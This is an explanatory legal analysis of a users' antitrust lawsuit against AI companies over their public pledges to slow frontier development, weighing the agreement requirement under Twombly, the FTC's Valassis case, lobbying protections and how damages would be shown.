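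Amodei's November essay addresses some of these concerns by asking for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. But thezvi doubts that some of the proposed duties would work well, because a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements without being candid.

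### The users' lawsuit

A group of AI users in Florida and California has sued over the September statements. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow AI development. The suit was at most three months old in early December, too soon for a court to have decided whether the companies broke the law.

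The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, publicly supported Amodei's call on the day he published it, but that does not mean they promised to follow it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's earlier pauses could each have been a separate response to the same security problems.

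The case against Google looks weaker on the public record because, according to Holland & Knight, its chief executive did not join the call that day. The plaintiffs might point to Google's work on the Standards Authority, but planning common tests does not in itself slow development.

Public statements can still expose companies to antitrust charges. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, with using a call to investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. The FTC did not need to prove that the rival had accepted, because the law it used covers invitations to collude. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under that law, but a future FTC could use it against a company that publicly offered to slow down if its competitors did the same.

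Amodei has a stronger defence where he asks for government action, because companies are allowed to lobby together for laws that reduce competition. That makes his November essay safer than a public offer to competitors. Anthropic also announced its six-week delay without making it depend on what anyone else did.

The users would also have to prove that the slowdown harmed them. They might argue that they paid the same subscription price for an older model than they would otherwise have had. To calculate damages, an expert would need to estimate when each missing model would have come out and how much better it would have been. Records of planned training runs would be the best evidence of this. If the companies had shared those records with each other, the plaintiffs could also show an agreement much more easily.
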